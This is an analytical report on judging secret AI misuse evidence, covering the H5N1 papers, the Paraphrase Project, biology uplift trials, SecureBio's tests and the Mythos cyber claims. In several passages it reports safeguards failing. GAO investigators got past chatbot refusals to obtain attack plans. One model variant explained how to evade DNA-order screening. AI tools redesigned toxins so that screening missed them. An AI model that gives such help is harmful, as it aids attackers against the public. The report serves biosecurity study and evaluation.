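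People's interests can push them towards publication as well as secrecy. NIH's role complicated this dispute because it had funded the research, and it managed the board and funded some of its members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who voted to publish both papers, admitted that the thought of offending NIH had crossed his mind, though he said he had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute concerned, called the idea of revenge against members "preposterous".

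#### What followed

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, according to a timeline by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Fouchier also needed an export licence, because the Dutch authorities had no law for blocking a scientific paper and instead applied export controls meant to stop the spread of weapons. CIDRAP News' *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 27 April that they had granted it.

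Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that a district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no case to bring. The appeal court did not decide whether a government may demand a licence for a scientific paper.

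Oversight did move to an earlier stage. On the first day of the March meeting, the US government told its agencies to review risky research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The American Society for Microbiology later set up a committee to flag worrying papers, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). The voluntary pause lasted a year, until 40 researchers ended it in January 2013, as MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* (2013) reports. But the board had also called for a secure way to share sensitive findings with people who needed them, and Patterson conceded in reply that nobody could build one quickly, if at all.

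### The Paraphrase Project

In October 2025, *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, who had built such a system for their own data. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. The researchers found that freely available AI software could redesign proteins of concern so that these checks did not reliably catch them. They then developed fixes that greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to still work. Microsoft led the study and calls it the Paraphrase Project.

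The work began in 2023 with one toxin, ricin. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recalled in The Tech (2025) that Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised him not to distribute the first study. In a Microsoft podcast, Bruce Wittmann said the main screening platforms had installed a fix within a week or two. The team extended the study to 72 toxins and viral proteins. It told DNA suppliers around the world in about July 2024, released a draft paper that December, and published in *Science* ten months later. According to Wittmann, the team had a paper within a month and expanded it within two, then spent between a year and a half and nearly two years deciding what to put in it.

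They asked whether putting each item in public would change the risk at all, compared with what an attacker could already do using open tools. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software, thought that people able to repeat the experiment within hours were close enough to the problem to include. He is quoted in Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* as seeing "no point in trying to erect a door behind them". By this test the team released a good deal that it had kept out of the 2024 draft. It still withheld three kinds of material, which it judged might make an attacker's work easier:

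- the redesigned protein sequences
- those sequences together with a record of which ones the screening software had caught
- the complete code for repeating the study

The peer reviewers at *Science* had asked for some of this material. Under the compromise, researchers apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, and give their identity, affiliation and intended use. An expert committee decides whether to grant access. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said the aim was to admit most applicants but be able to rule some out. Applicants without a recognisable institution can explain why, and those rejected receive the reasons and can respond. Successful applicants sign agreements that include non-disclosure terms.

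The arrangement has no fixed end. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company gave IBBIS an endowment to run it "in perpetuity". The rules allow IBBIS to release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS cannot continue.

The project does well on most of the five questions. The team compared the risk with what was already public, warned the defenders first, and later withheld less. The project had an easier problem than the bird flu redaction, which partly explains why it succeeded where the redaction failed. The main defenders were DNA suppliers and the makers of their software, a small group with an industry body, whereas the bird flu data might have mattered to officials wherever the virus was circulating.

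It is less clear whether the danger will expire. The repairs address the gap the team found, but Alexanian expects better design tools to open new ones. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, a co-author, pointed out that the study's tools were already two years old and wanted a similar study every six months. The record of what the software once missed should become less useful to an attacker as suppliers update their systems, but the code could stay useful for longer.

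Outsiders still have to take some things on trust. Microsoft co-wrote the study and paid for the body that guards its data, although IBBIS and the committee make the decisions. A scientist who gains access and finds a mistake may be unable to publish the details that prove it. The main study also relied on computer predictions of whether the redesigned proteins would keep their shape, without making the proteins. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues have since tested this in the laboratory with harmless substitutes, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. There is also no agreed standard for deciding what to keep secret. Diggans told a National Academies workshop that the field needs "more formal norms" for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard.

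### Options between full publication and silence

A developer with misuse evidence has more choices than to publish all of it or none. From most open to least, the main ones are these:

| Option | What outsiders get | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted methods | The finding, its size and the general approach | That the hidden steps happened as described |
| Tiered access | Vetted applicants can repeat the work | That the gatekeeper chooses applicants fairly |
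| Hosted access | Users can query a model on its owner's computers | That it is the same model the owner tested |
| Test on sealed hardware | A score, with the model and questions both hidden | That the questions measure the danger |
| Attested summary | A third party's verdict on the hidden material | That party's competence and independence |
| Silence | Nothing, or at most a hash commitment, a code that can later show that a document existed unchanged | Everything |

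The right level of secrecy may differ for each part of a finding. The Paraphrase team published its main results, had IBBIS control access to its data, and warned suppliers privately.

Carter and Butchello propose matching restrictions to risk, though their scheme covers AI tools used in biology, not evidence about them. They sort tools into four risk levels and would release only the lowest openly and in full. For the other three, users would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter checks as the risk rises. The owner can relax those checks by a step if it hosts the tool, because it can then monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. Someone who has a full copy can remove the safeguards, and the developer can never get the copy back.

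They also insist on fair access. Criteria should be transparent, defensible and consistent, so that a scientist in unusual circumstances is not excluded for lacking a recognized affiliation. A developer that shares evidence only with reviewers it likes fails that standard, even if its security is good.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts the data used to train biological models into five Biosecurity Data Levels. The lowest, BDL-0, covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The highest, BDL-4, covers data that could teach a model how viruses become more dangerous to people. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data, which avoids trying to restrict data that is already widely available.

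The scheme assumes that laboratory data on how viruses behave add a lot to what a model can learn from genetic sequences alone, as the researchers acknowledge. Some existing models predict a virus's success from sequences only, and if that approach works well enough, the levels would need redrawing. Jaime Yassif of NTI says it is still an open question how widely to draw such limits. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a related proposal in *Science*, recommends that governments reassess the restrictions regularly.

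Secrecy can also become harmful when circumstances change. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the worry that such controls would have covered data scientists urgently needed in early 2020. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the limits for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The exemption is sensible, but somebody would have to recognise the outbreak and lift the limits within days.

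For the most sensitive data, they recommend trusted research environments, where researchers send their code to the data and only checked results come out. OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse English health records, works this way. A related technique, confidential computing, runs a calculation inside protected hardware so that even the computer's administrators cannot read the data.

A misuse test could use the same idea. An outside group would supply secret questions, the developer would supply its model, and the hardware would release a score without showing either side the other's material. This would keep the questions out of the model's training data. But confidential computing needs specialised equipment that few academics can get. Bloomfield and colleagues' examples of research environments come from health research, and they say these have not been shown to work for large-scale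 AI training. They also call durably hiding sensitive data during research "an unsolved problem" that may prove very difficult or impossible.

Even a perfectly sealed test would show only that a particular model got a certain score on a certain set of questions. Someone would still have to judge whether the questions were good and whether the testers had drawn out the model's full ability. The score alone could mislead readers more than a redacted paper that describes its methods.

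An attested summary relies on a person instead of a machine. Osterholm and Patterson's quarrel over the classified briefing shows how much depends on who is chosen. An attester should say what they saw and what they could not see, not just that they found the evidence convincing.

### "The real evidence is too dangerous to share"

Some researchers who warn about AI and biological weapons say that their public studies are only part of the reason they are worried, and that the rest is too dangerous to share. Critics object that this makes the belief impossible to refute, because if a public study finds no uplift, the believer can point to private evidence that outsiders cannot examine. A sincere researcher who has misread a dangerous example will go on misreading it, because the people who would notice the mistake never see the example. Critics add that anyone who uses secret evidence to argue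 for new laws should meet a much higher standard of reasoning than usual, since governments and lobbyists can always claim to have such evidence when they need it. In 2003 the American and British governments justified invading Iraq partly with secret intelligence about weapons that inspectors later failed to find.

Biosecurity researchers reply that the hazard is real and that those who withhold evidence about it do so honestly. A realistic account of how a novice could make a pandemic virus might lead someone to try it. Scientists who know of such a method will seem unreasonably worried to people who don't, because their public arguments leave out the evidence that convinced them. Democracies already make laws about nuclear weapons and espionage using facts that most citizens never see.

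Both sides can find support in the Paraphrase Project. In early 2024 the team was keeping secret a flaw that it considered too dangerous to publish. Screening companies confirmed the flaw in their own software and repaired it, so a sceptic who had dismissed the secrecy as an excuse would have been wrong. Yet the team later decided that it could safely release much more than it had at first, which means that honest people had withheld too much. Alexanian said that scientists who had read earlier warnings with little data found the team's paper much more convincing.

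The bird flu case weakens the claim that secret evidence can never be refuted. Twelve board members voted to publish Fouchier's findings after the researchers explained them in closed meetings, so people with access can change their minds. The case also weakens the claim that outsiders would agree if they could see the evidence, because eighteen experts read the same manuscript and split 12 to 6 over whether it would help someone cause harm in the near term. Readers therefore learn little from hearing that experts who have seen the evidence are alarmed, unless they also know how many experts saw it and how many were not alarmed.

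The comparison with nuclear secrets shows that a government may sometimes act on evidence it cannot publish, but not that any particular secret claim is correct. Governments also have some ways to check secret claims, such as giving legislators and judges access to classified files, though even these did not prevent the mistake over Iraq's weapons. A company or research group has no such checks unless it invites outsiders to review its evidence.

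The critics' best point is that most arguments for a policy need very little secret evidence. For example, the case for making developers legally liable when criminals misuse models that anyone can download assumes that models can help with weapons, or soon will; that safeguards can prevent much of this while a company controls the model; that anyone with a downloaded copy can remove the safeguards; and that liability would make companies more careful. Only the claim about weapons might depend on information too hazardous to publish, so people can debate the others publicly.

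Researchers can publish part of even that claim. They can't safely publish the steps for making a pathogen, but they can report how many people made progress on those steps with a model and how many did with the internet alone. UK AISI published a comparison of this kind for its virus protocols and kept the protocols private. A researcher who also withholds the comparison is keeping more secret than the hazard requires, and readers have good reason to discount the claim.

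Researchers could also say in advance what result would make them less worried, and pay a few informed critics to examine the hidden part. The critics will probably have to sign non-disclosure terms like those at IBBIS. They may be unable to publish what they saw, but they should insist on the right to say whether it changed their minds.

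## Comparing misuse claims with tests run by outsiders

Outsiders can run tests similar to the ones a company keeps secret. Academics, non-profit groups and government bodies have been testing AI models on biology since 2023 and have published many of the results. A reader who cannot see a company's evidence can at least check how well its claims fit these results.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides the public tests by what they measure: what a model knows, how useful it is on research tasks, whether it refuses dangerous requests, and whether it changes what people can do. Even a strong result on any of these tests leaves part of the route to a weapon untested.

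| Test | What happens | What a strong result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | A model answers written questions | The model knows relevant facts | Whether anyone could put them to use |
| Troubleshooting benchmark | A model works out why a laboratory procedure failed | The model could replace some expert advice | Whether a beginner would ask the right question or could act on the answer |
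| Planning trial | People write a plan, with or without a model | The model improves plans on paper | Whether those people could carry out the plan |
| Laboratory trial on a benign proxy task | People do harmless laboratory work, with or without a model | The model improves practical skill | Getting materials and a laboratory, and moving from a harmless organism to a dangerous one |
| Refusal test or covert test | Testers ask for dangerous help | The safeguards can fail | How much the answers would help |

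WMDP, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, thought many of them read like a science quiz. They also had doubts about ProtocolQA, one of the tests OpenAI used for o3, because a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. In that test, a model has to spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols. They considered SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test much more informative, because its makers tried to choose practical questions with no answer online. A researcher who worked on the main laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026) that o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on that test's questions in their own specialities.

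A low score on these tests would be good evidence against an alarming claim, since a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much use to a terrorist. Ho and Berg consider a high score much more ambiguous, because benchmarks almost always leave out the complications of real work. By mid-2025 leading models had outscored human experts on most public biology benchmarks, so a reader learns little from hearing that the model behind a withheld finding also scores well on them.

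### Planning trials from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 researchers asked three small groups of students without scientific training to plan a biological attack with the help of chatbots, and concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. The study had no comparison group, so it was unclear how far the students would have got with a search engine. Two studies in 2024 included a comparison group. The research organisation RAND had 45 people plan attacks, some with a model and the internet and some with the internet alone, and expert graders found no significant difference between the plans. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates and found at most a mild improvement, which was not statistically significant.

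Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed these studies and concluded that the models of the day were not meaningfully more helpful than the internet for planning an attack. Their larger argument was that planning is only an early stage. An attacker must also obtain materials, master laboratory skills, and make and release the agent. Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment that connected better information to any of these later steps. They wanted testers to study the whole chain and policymakers to focus on AI tools built for biology instead of every general-purpose model.

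The paper overstates the evidence in one place. The caption of its table of early studies says that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, but the table records that Anthropic found "minor uplift" from Claude 3 in 2024 and did not make clear whether it was significant. A study of 45 people can also easily miss a moderate effect. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell language models and would bear some of the cost of rules about biological risk, although others came from universities and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research charity.

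The results changed with the two-day planning trial described earlier, in which people with Claude wrote much better plans than people without it. The trial was part of the evidence for Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a stricter set of safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten participants, whom Anthropic recruited through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In April 2024 Deloitte had bought Gryphon Scientific, the firm that worked on both the RAND and the OpenAI studies, so Anthropic is less likely to have got a different answer just by hiring a more alarmist grader.

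With groups that small, one or two unusually able people can shift an average a lot. The scoring is also hard to interpret. Ho and Berg point out that the internet group scored 25% and that Anthropic set the mark for "significant additional risk" at five times that score. That would be 125%, which makes no sense if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the scale or the rubric, though publishing the range of possible scores would not have helped a terrorist.

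Anthropic claimed only that it could not rule out the danger, and it admitted that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift". Perrigo's press report, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, gave a slightly stronger message, citing the view of Anthropic's chief scientist that the newest models might be able to help would-be terrorists engineer a pandemic.

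Later planning trials support the same conclusion. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, records a virology trial in which people without a model averaged 0.27 and the best-assisted group averaged 0.68. People using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study from outside the companies, reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

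Peppin and colleagues' conclusion about planning was reasonable for the models of 2024, but it no longer holds. Testing their argument about the rest of the chain required a different kind of experiment.

### Weak evidence and justified precautions

In June 2025, a month after Anthropic decided to turn on its stricter safeguards, Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They still concluded that Anthropic's decision had been largely right.

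Their reasoning starts from the limits of the tests. The public benchmarks no longer distinguished between models, and readers had to take the companies' word for the private tests. No company had tested the obstacles that sceptics consider most important, which are access to a well-equipped laboratory and the physical skill that comes only with practice. So the tests could not show that the danger was real, but they also could not show that these obstacles would prevent misuse. The results on what the tests did cover, from factual knowledge to troubleshooting and planning, had gone from reassuring to worrying within about two years.

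They also doubted that the obstacles the sceptics cited were as serious as they sounded. Virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other difficulties, and many people already have access to laboratories. They noted that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings delay and expense.

The argument is persuasive about a decision like Anthropic's, where the company was adding filters to its own product and the alternative was to release a model it could not show to be safe. But danger can never be ruled out for a model that scores well on everything measurable, so the same reasoning would justify safeguards on almost any strong model, including one that later turned out to be harmless. The precaution reflects a choice about which mistake would be worse, and is not further evidence that the model is dangerous. Ho and Berg thought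 laboratory trials, perhaps every six months, could provide much stronger evidence.

### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that tests how AI affects laboratory work, ran a trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February. The trial's 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Earlier public trials of hands-on work had ten participants or fewer.

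The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes, and measuring genetic material. Together the tasks simulate building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know who had used a model.

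The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with any effect from cutting a novice's chances by about three quarters to more than doubling them.

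The interval is wide because almost every participant failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measurements slightly favoured the models. With a model, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% without, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* sums this up as a positive trend that is not statistically significant, which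 seems fair.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and novices were poorly equipped to notice these errors. Over the eight weeks, people using models became less convinced that the models were helping. People without them, who are in a similar position to most participants in the public debate, became more convinced that a model would have helped.

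It is easy to argue that the trial overstates the danger, or that it understates it. Participants had a laboratory and materials that a criminal would have to find without attracting attention, and they never had to join the steps into a single project. On the other hand, they had eight weeks, four hours of training in using AI, and no strong motive. Forty per cent of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to look at. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. (An industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, helped to pay for the study and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.)

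Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, reviewed the evidence in September and concluded that AI uplift exists but mainly affects digital rather than physical work. This partly vindicates Peppin and colleagues, who had said that practical skill and access would remain the obstacle. But according to a later analysis that Chan and colleagues also cite, the skill barrier is overstated. Chan and colleagues add that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. If they are right, the largest public trial recruited few of the people AI would help most.

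### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

The models in Active Site's trial are now more than a year old. For the newest ones, outsiders' evidence comes mostly from tests on computers, such as those that SecureBio ran on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described on 2 December 2026. It tested versions of one underlying model with different layers of protection:

- a version with no biological safeguards at all, which SecureBio calls "railfree"
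- a version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, so that only the model's own training could make it refuse
- versions with the full set of protections that the public would get

Testing several versions of the model helps answer separate questions that a single score would combine. The version without safeguards gives the best measure of what the model can do, and the public versions show what an ordinary user would get. The middle version shows what protection would remain if someone got past the filters, or if OpenAI turned them off for a trusted customer.

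SecureBio found mixed changes in the model's ability and no sudden jump. The model scored 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about three points above its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and did equally well on a revised version that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts. It improved a little on a test about human pathogens but did worse than GPT-6 Astra on a test of molecular biology and another of highly specialised knowledge. The version without safeguards was slightly worse at evading DNA suppliers' checks than GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 72.8%. When asked to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers alone, it reached 78% to 107% of the original tools' performance.

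Because the knowledge scores leave out refused questions, they do not show how much help a user would get.

The most important finding, described earlier, was that the middle version hardly ever refused to help evade DNA checks. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then explained how to evade the checks anyway. SecureBio thought this reduced the direct risk, but that a user could apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence. OpenAI replaced this version with one that always refused. The fully protected versions had refused such requests throughout.

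A reader can give this evidence a good deal of weight. SecureBio chose its own methods, though OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, and SecureBio reported a fault that OpenAI corrected before release. But the refusal figures come from one benchmark, and a model that refuses a fixed set of requests may still answer them if they are reworded. Marshall and colleagues, who built SecureBio's separate refusal test, BioTIER, describe such tests as a complement to uplift studies because refusal tests measure whether a model answers, not how much the answer would help.

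### The GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested the safeguards of four popular chatbots without telling the companies. They posed as ordinary users and asked for help with attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* became public on 18 November.

GAO chose the four most used platforms in the United States: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and two to an attack on the electrical grid. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that GAO's investigators began with prewritten prompts, which failed on all four platforms, and then improvised. They planned to give up on a platform after 24 working hours without a usable result, but they got one from each platform in less than 12.

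All four had at some point refused, removed material or suspended the account, but GAO got past these defences with what it called common techniques. It checked the results by consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visiting suggested locations. It built nothing and could not verify every step. GAO used "viable" to mean that someone "would likely be able to carry out plans made with the information provided", not that the attack would succeed.

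GAO concluded that the platforms had assembled existing information within hours instead of weeks or months. Its four tests had no comparison group working without AI, so the time saving is the agency's judgement, not a measured uplift. Because GAO ran only one scenario per platform, the results can't be used to rank the four products.

According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO withheld the prompts and the attack "recipes" for safety reasons, and replaced the companies' names with letters when describing what each platform had done. Withholding the prompts and recipes is easy to defend, since the recipes could help an attacker and readers can understand the result without them. The public benefit of hiding the names is less clear. It might keep attackers from choosing the weakest product, but it also spares the companies some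 embarrassment, and all four say they have improved their products since the tests.

According to Brinsa, OpenAI replied that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that only three fell short of its current policy. GAO considered the whole conversation, which left its investigator with a plan GAO considered viable. A developer could truthfully report that more than 99% of responses met its rules even if a patient user got what they wanted. When a company cites a refusal rate to defend a withheld safety finding, a reader should ask whether it counted single answers or whole attempts.

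The tests support the general claim that determined users can get around chatbot safeguards, but they provide little evidence about biological weapons. Neither scenario involved biology, building an explosive device does not require growing a virus, and both Anthropic and OpenAI run separate filters for dangerous biology.

### How far a null result should lower belief

Suppose a developer says that its model tripled the odds that a novice would complete the laboratory steps for making a virus, based on a private trial it will not publish. A reader thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false, then learns that Active Site found no significant difference. How much should the reader's belief fall?

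If a reader knows only that a trial found "no significant difference", their confidence in the misuse claim should fall somewhat. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, so it would have missed a real effect of that size about 27% of the time. If models made no difference, a trial using the usual 5% significance threshold would report no significant difference about 95% of the time. Dividing 27 by 95 gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.28, which means the null result is about 0.28 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A reader who started at 50% confidence would fall to about 22%. For a claim that the model only doubled the odds, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 0.67, and confidence would fall from 50% to 40%.

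The counts are more informative. Nine people finished the central tasks, and four had used models. The two groups were almost the same size, so if models made no difference, each finisher was about equally likely to come from either. If models doubled the odds of finishing, about two thirds of the finishers should have come from the group with models, and four out of nine would be a fairly unusual result. The table gives the chance of exactly four under each assumption and the updated probability for a reader who began at 50%.

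| Claimed effect on the odds of finishing | Expected share of finishers who used models | Chance of exactly 4 out of 9 | Belief after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 24% | (the comparison) |
| Doubled | 67% | 10% | 29% |
| Tripled | 75% | 4% | 13% |
| Five times | 84% | 0.7% | 3% |

A null result from a small trial can be strong evidence against a large claimed effect but only weak evidence against a modest one. The summary "AI doesn't help novices" is much less informative than knowing that four people finished in one group and five in the other.

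All these figures assume that the private claim and the public trial concern the same thing, which they rarely do. A withheld finding may involve a newer model, more skilled users or a different task. If the reader thinks there was only a 50% chance that the effect would have been present in Active Site's trial even if the developer's claim is true, the likelihood ratio for the tripling claim is halfway between 0.15 and 1, or about 0.58. Belief then falls from 50% to 37% instead of 13%. If the chance was only 10%, belief falls to 48%. For a claim about GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out fifteen months after the trial ended, 48% is probably closer to right. For a claim about Claude Opus 4, which participants actually used, the reader should stay close to the table's figures.

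Anthropic found in 2025 that people with Claude wrote better plans. Active Site's trial did not test plans, so its null result gives almost no reason to doubt that finding. It does give a reason to doubt that better plans lead to working weapons, which Anthropic had itself described as uncertain.

Forecasters who went through a similar exercise changed their estimates modestly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12% of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI models as well. The virologists overestimated most, forecasting 30% and 40%.

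Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Only 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and novices with chatbots have little to do with most accidents, so a small change was sensible. When the researchers asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices finished with models and 5% finished without them, the median rose to 0.7%.

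## Checking cyber claims before and after the flaws are patched

Readers of the biological evidence mostly have to rely on public trials that resemble the hidden ones. The details of a software flaw often become public later, because the person who reports it usually withholds them only until there has been time for a repair. A reader who hears an alarming cyber claim can ask when it will become checkable and return to it then.

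### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers call the usual arrangement coordinated disclosure. It runs roughly like this:

1. Someone finds a flaw and confirms that it is real.
2. They report it privately to the software's maintainer (the person or company responsible for it) and set a date for publication, commonly 90 days away.
3. The maintainer checks the report and writes a repair, called a patch.
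4. The maintainer releases the patch, often with a CVE number, which is an entry in a public catalogue of known flaws.
5. Users install the patch, which can take anything from hours to years.
6. The finder publishes the details, either some time after the patch or when the deadline passes.

A disclosure deadline keeps a maintainer from delaying a fix indefinitely and limits how long the public has to take the finder's word. By releasing a patch, the maintainer in effect agrees that something needed fixing. If the program is open source, a competent programmer can then compare the old code with the new and test the old version for the flaw.

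Some claims remain unconfirmed even after a flaw is patched. If a company reports that its model found a 27-year-old bug with no human help, the code history can confirm the bug and its age, but the claim that no human helped still depends on the company's own records.

### Thousands of flaws, almost all unpatched

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to about 50 organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic said it had used the model to find "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities" (flaws unknown to the software's developers), many of them critical, in every major operating system and web browser.

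*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical account, but it described only a few of the flaws in detail because over 99% were still unpatched. One of those few was the 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's researchers had given the model the source code of many programs and asked it to look for flaws. They then asked a fresh copy of the model to throw out the trivial reports. Professional reviewers checked the most serious findings before anything went to a maintainer, and this was slow.

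By April the reviewers had checked 198 reports. They gave the flaw the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of them and a rating within one level of Claude's in 98%. Anthropic reasoned that if the rest of the findings held up equally well, it had found over a thousand additional critical flaws and thousands more rated high. It acknowledged that it could not be certain how severe these were.

### Objections and replies

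Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that a claim of thousands of flaws rested on 198 manual reviews. The size of the sample is less of a problem than how it was chosen. If Anthropic had picked the 198 at random, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between about 85% and 93%. But the reviewers got the highest-severity findings first, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the thousands further down the list were equally good.

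The article also noted, fairly, that Anthropic did not consider one of its showpieces, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, critical. But it reported that Mythos Preview could not exploit any of the Linux flaws it had found, although the same post describes several working attacks that give an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine.

Security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie made a better objection in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. They called the examples "a highlight reel" and asked how often the model had flagged sound code. Agreement about severity does not answer that question. If a model produces thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* found neither a false-positive rate nor a count of the flaws in Anthropic's 244-page system card.

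Anthropic partly answered this in the April post. Most of the bugs it described were errors in how a program handles memory, which a standard testing tool can confirm automatically. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reported 112 Firefox bugs to Mozilla, and all of them turned out to be real. This is reassuring about memory errors but provides little evidence about other kinds of flaw.

The most quoted number from the launch was 181. Anthropic took flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, all of which Mozilla had already patched, and had each model repeatedly try to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview 181 times. Schneier and Lie wrote of "181 usable attacks", which makes it easy to miss that the figure counts successful attempts, not separate flaws. A few easily exploited bugs could account for most of them. The attacks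 also ran against a test copy of part of Firefox, without the browser's outer layers of defence. The comparison between the two models still holds, since both had the same material to work with, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview could exploit 181 different bugs.

According to Schneier and Lie, the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. How much this shows depends heavily on whether those models searched whole programs or already knew roughly where to look, which is much easier. Responding to the general point about smaller models, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that finding bugs was never their main worry. They were most concerned that Mythos Preview could build the bugs into complete attacks.

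If Aisle is right that cheap public models can find the same flaws, keeping Mythos Preview away from the public protects less. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute soon found an OpenAI model performing at a similar level, and attributed this to general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. The institute also found that models whose weights anyone can download were closing the gap to the leaders, but cautioned that this did not predict whether they would match the latest jump.

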